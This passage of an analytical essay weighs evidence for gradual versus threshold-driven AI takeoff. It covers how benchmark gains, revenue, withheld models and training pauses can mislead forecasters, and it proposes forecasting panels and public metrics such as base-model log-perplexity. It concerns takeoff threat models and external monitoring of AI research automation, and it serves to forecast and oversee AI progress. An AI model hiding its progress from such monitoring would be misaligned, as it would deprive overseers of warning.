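Fast benchmark gains are weak evidence for either view, though people often cite them as evidence for a fast takeoff. Gradualists expect weaker systems to improve quickly, and Yudkowsky's theory also allows it. If a year of rapid gains were 90% likely under one view and 80% likely under the other, seeing such a year would move even odds only to 53:47.

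Short timelines are similar because they concern when a takeoff starts, not what it looks like. Patel reports that Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. But thezvi observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

AI revenue would better distinguish the two views if it were much larger than it is today. Anthropic's revenue of roughly $65 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, and a theory with a threshold is easily compatible with a successful industry of that size. Yudkowsky disputed a scenario with trillions of dollars in research investment and probably trillions in revenue, so revenue on that scale would be much better evidence against his view, especially if AI still couldn't do research without people.

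Experts who shorten their estimates are often responding to the same evidence. Many did so after METR's report, so treating each revision as separate evidence would count the report many times. In *AI #194*, thezvi argued that people had updated too much. The experts' new estimates may be better than the old ones, but most of them predict dates rather than the speed of takeoff.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer is also less informative than it looks. In the discussion of Kwa's calculation, one reader said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Another considered a case in which engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up. Even instant coding would then at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means that some of the assumptions are wrong, perhaps because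 much of the extra code has little value.

OpenAI similarly warns that its data cover writing code and running experiments, tasks that are easy to measure but may not be the bottlenecks. A large speed-up in these tasks would fit either view. The time people spend on the remaining tasks would be more informative.

### What can distort the measurements

A pause in training can make steady progress look like a threshold. Suppose a company's methods improve by one index point a month and it trains a new model every three months, so each model scores three points more than the last. The company then stops training for six months but continues its research. The next model comes nine months after the previous one and scores nine points more. The index shows a flat stretch followed by a jump three times the usual size, though the methods improved at the same rate throughout. Pausing research as well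 would avoid the jump, but then forecasters couldn't tell whether AI-driven progress had been about to accelerate.

Forecasters therefore need to know what a company paused and for how long, which they can't infer from calls for restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic's share-offering document states that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

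Withheld models cause a similar problem because a long delay before release can hide acceleration inside a company. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing each model's score and the date they finished training it, even if they never release the model.

Tests that models have nearly mastered can't measure a large jump in ability. A model that scores 99% where its predecessor scored 95% may be slightly better or vastly better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If testers switch to harder tests, they need to run older models on them too, or they can't tell how much of the change in scores came from the new questions.

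Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because the data is private. Even METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

People with the same data may still disagree about what each side predicted. Gradualists can usually find a precursor afterwards, and believers in a threshold can reply that it was too weak to count or that the real threshold is still ahead. thezvi expects AI to gain abilities that nobody was considering, some of which will seem obvious in hindsight. To test the two views, each side would have to say beforehand which systems would count as precursors and how large their effects must be.

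People also exaggerate how much a single outcome discredits a forecaster. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that some will treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that everyone who worried about it was wrong. Christiano's forecast is a one-in-three chance, while a sceptic's is 2%. If the year passes without such an AI and nobody has slowed development, an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should favour the sceptic by about 60:40. If the AI arrives, the observer should favour Christiano by about 94:6. Christiano's forecast assumed no slowdown, so a quiet year would be even weaker evidence against him if development had been slowed.

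### How to test whether forecasters would be surprised

A takeoff happens at most once, so anyone testing beforehand whether it would surprise forecasters has to use smaller advances. They could ask a panel for probabilities on many possible breaks in AI trends, such as a model that beats the ECI trend by a year of progress within the next six months. If the panel correctly gave each of forty independent events a 5% chance, the probability of eight or more occurring would be less than one in a thousand, so a panel that saw eight would almost certainly have been underestimating breaks. In practice, one change in research could cause several of the events, which would make eight weaker evidence of underestimation.

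The panel could also repeat its forecasts a year, six months and one month before each deadline. If its probabilities usually rose as an advance approached, forecasters were getting some warning. If they stayed low until the last month, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that people don't recognise the signs in time. The organisers would have to include advances that didn't happen, to check that the panel wasn't simply raising its probabilities before every deadline.

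Forecasts need to cover how fast AI will improve as well as when it will reach a milestone, because two people can agree on an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 and disagree completely about how much AI will improve in the following year. A better question would be how likely the ECI is to rise by more than 31 points, about twice its recent yearly gain, in the 12 months after AI can do most AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the pilot study with a question about a threefold acceleration, shows that experts and superforecasters can answer questions of this kind. Repeating the study regularly would show whether their answers change as evidence comes in.

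Forecasting questions need conditions that someone can check. "Most AI research" is too vague, since AI might write nearly all the code while people still choose every experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes an experiment that could provide a clearer condition by comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. In an invented example where mixed teams score 100, AI alone might score 20, 40, 65 and 90 in successive years, and forecasters could see full automation approaching. Scores of 20, 22, 25 and 90 would look much more like a threshold. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison often, because an annual test could miss a rise that took six months.

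These experiments are expensive, and people's skills vary more between tests than a fixed AI model's do. The tasks may also leave out the ambiguous, long-running work that matters most in a laboratory. A small gap between AI alone and mixed teams of people and AI would therefore be a reason to look for faster progress inside companies, but it would not prove that AI could run the whole research process.

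### Public measures of the pace of progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures in all, because each has weaknesses that others can partly make up for. Several bear directly on takeoff:

- how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance
- how researchers divide their time between different activities
- how companies divide their computing power between training, experiments and running AI internally
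- what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of people

If a company's researchers spent less time on experiments while its software improved faster on a fixed amount of computing power, that would be much stronger evidence of AI-driven acceleration than if the company had simply bought more chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling ahead, which is one of the things forecasters most need to see.

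OpenAI went further in November 2026 by publishing the log-perplexity of its base models over several years. Log-perplexity is a model's average surprise at each next token, or piece of text, on the same logarithmic score used for forecasters, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI calculated it on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki links the scores to abilities:

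| Log-perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Converse fluently |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason productively in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

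Perplexity would have been a poor guide to much of recent AI progress. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later training and from reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. The bend that Epoch AI found in the ECI in 2024 falls within this period of flat perplexity. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

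Companies' scores per token are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 300 bits to encode the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides it into 250 tokens and scores 1.2 bits per token, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.5. They predict the text equally well, at 0.3 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte for this reason. They would also need a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on.

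Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's tokens and test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between 0.819 and 0.76 is about three quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely compare companies' base models this directly, though the comparison leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards.

Equal gaps between scores may not represent equal progress, because some of the text is impossible to predict and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that can still be removed. If it is 0.3, the same improvement removes only about 17%. Near the limit, scores would improve more slowly even if the models' abilities were growing faster, so a forecaster who looked only at the slope could mistake an acceleration for a slowdown.

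Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's publication and hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait. According to thezvi, the company is in a quiet period until 14 December after its share offering, and investors could ask why an important figure was missing from the offering document.

Published scores would let forecasters test one of Yudkowsky's main claims. He responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that the thresholds weren't clear beforehand. Before any company reaches 0.70, a panel could estimate how likely a model at that score is to have each ability on a list, including running a long machine-learning project without help. The organisers would need to fix the tests in advance and let the panel add abilities to the list. If the panel did no better than a simple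 extrapolation from existing benchmarks, the perplexity series would be a useful record of the pace of progress but would give little extra warning of what the next models could do.
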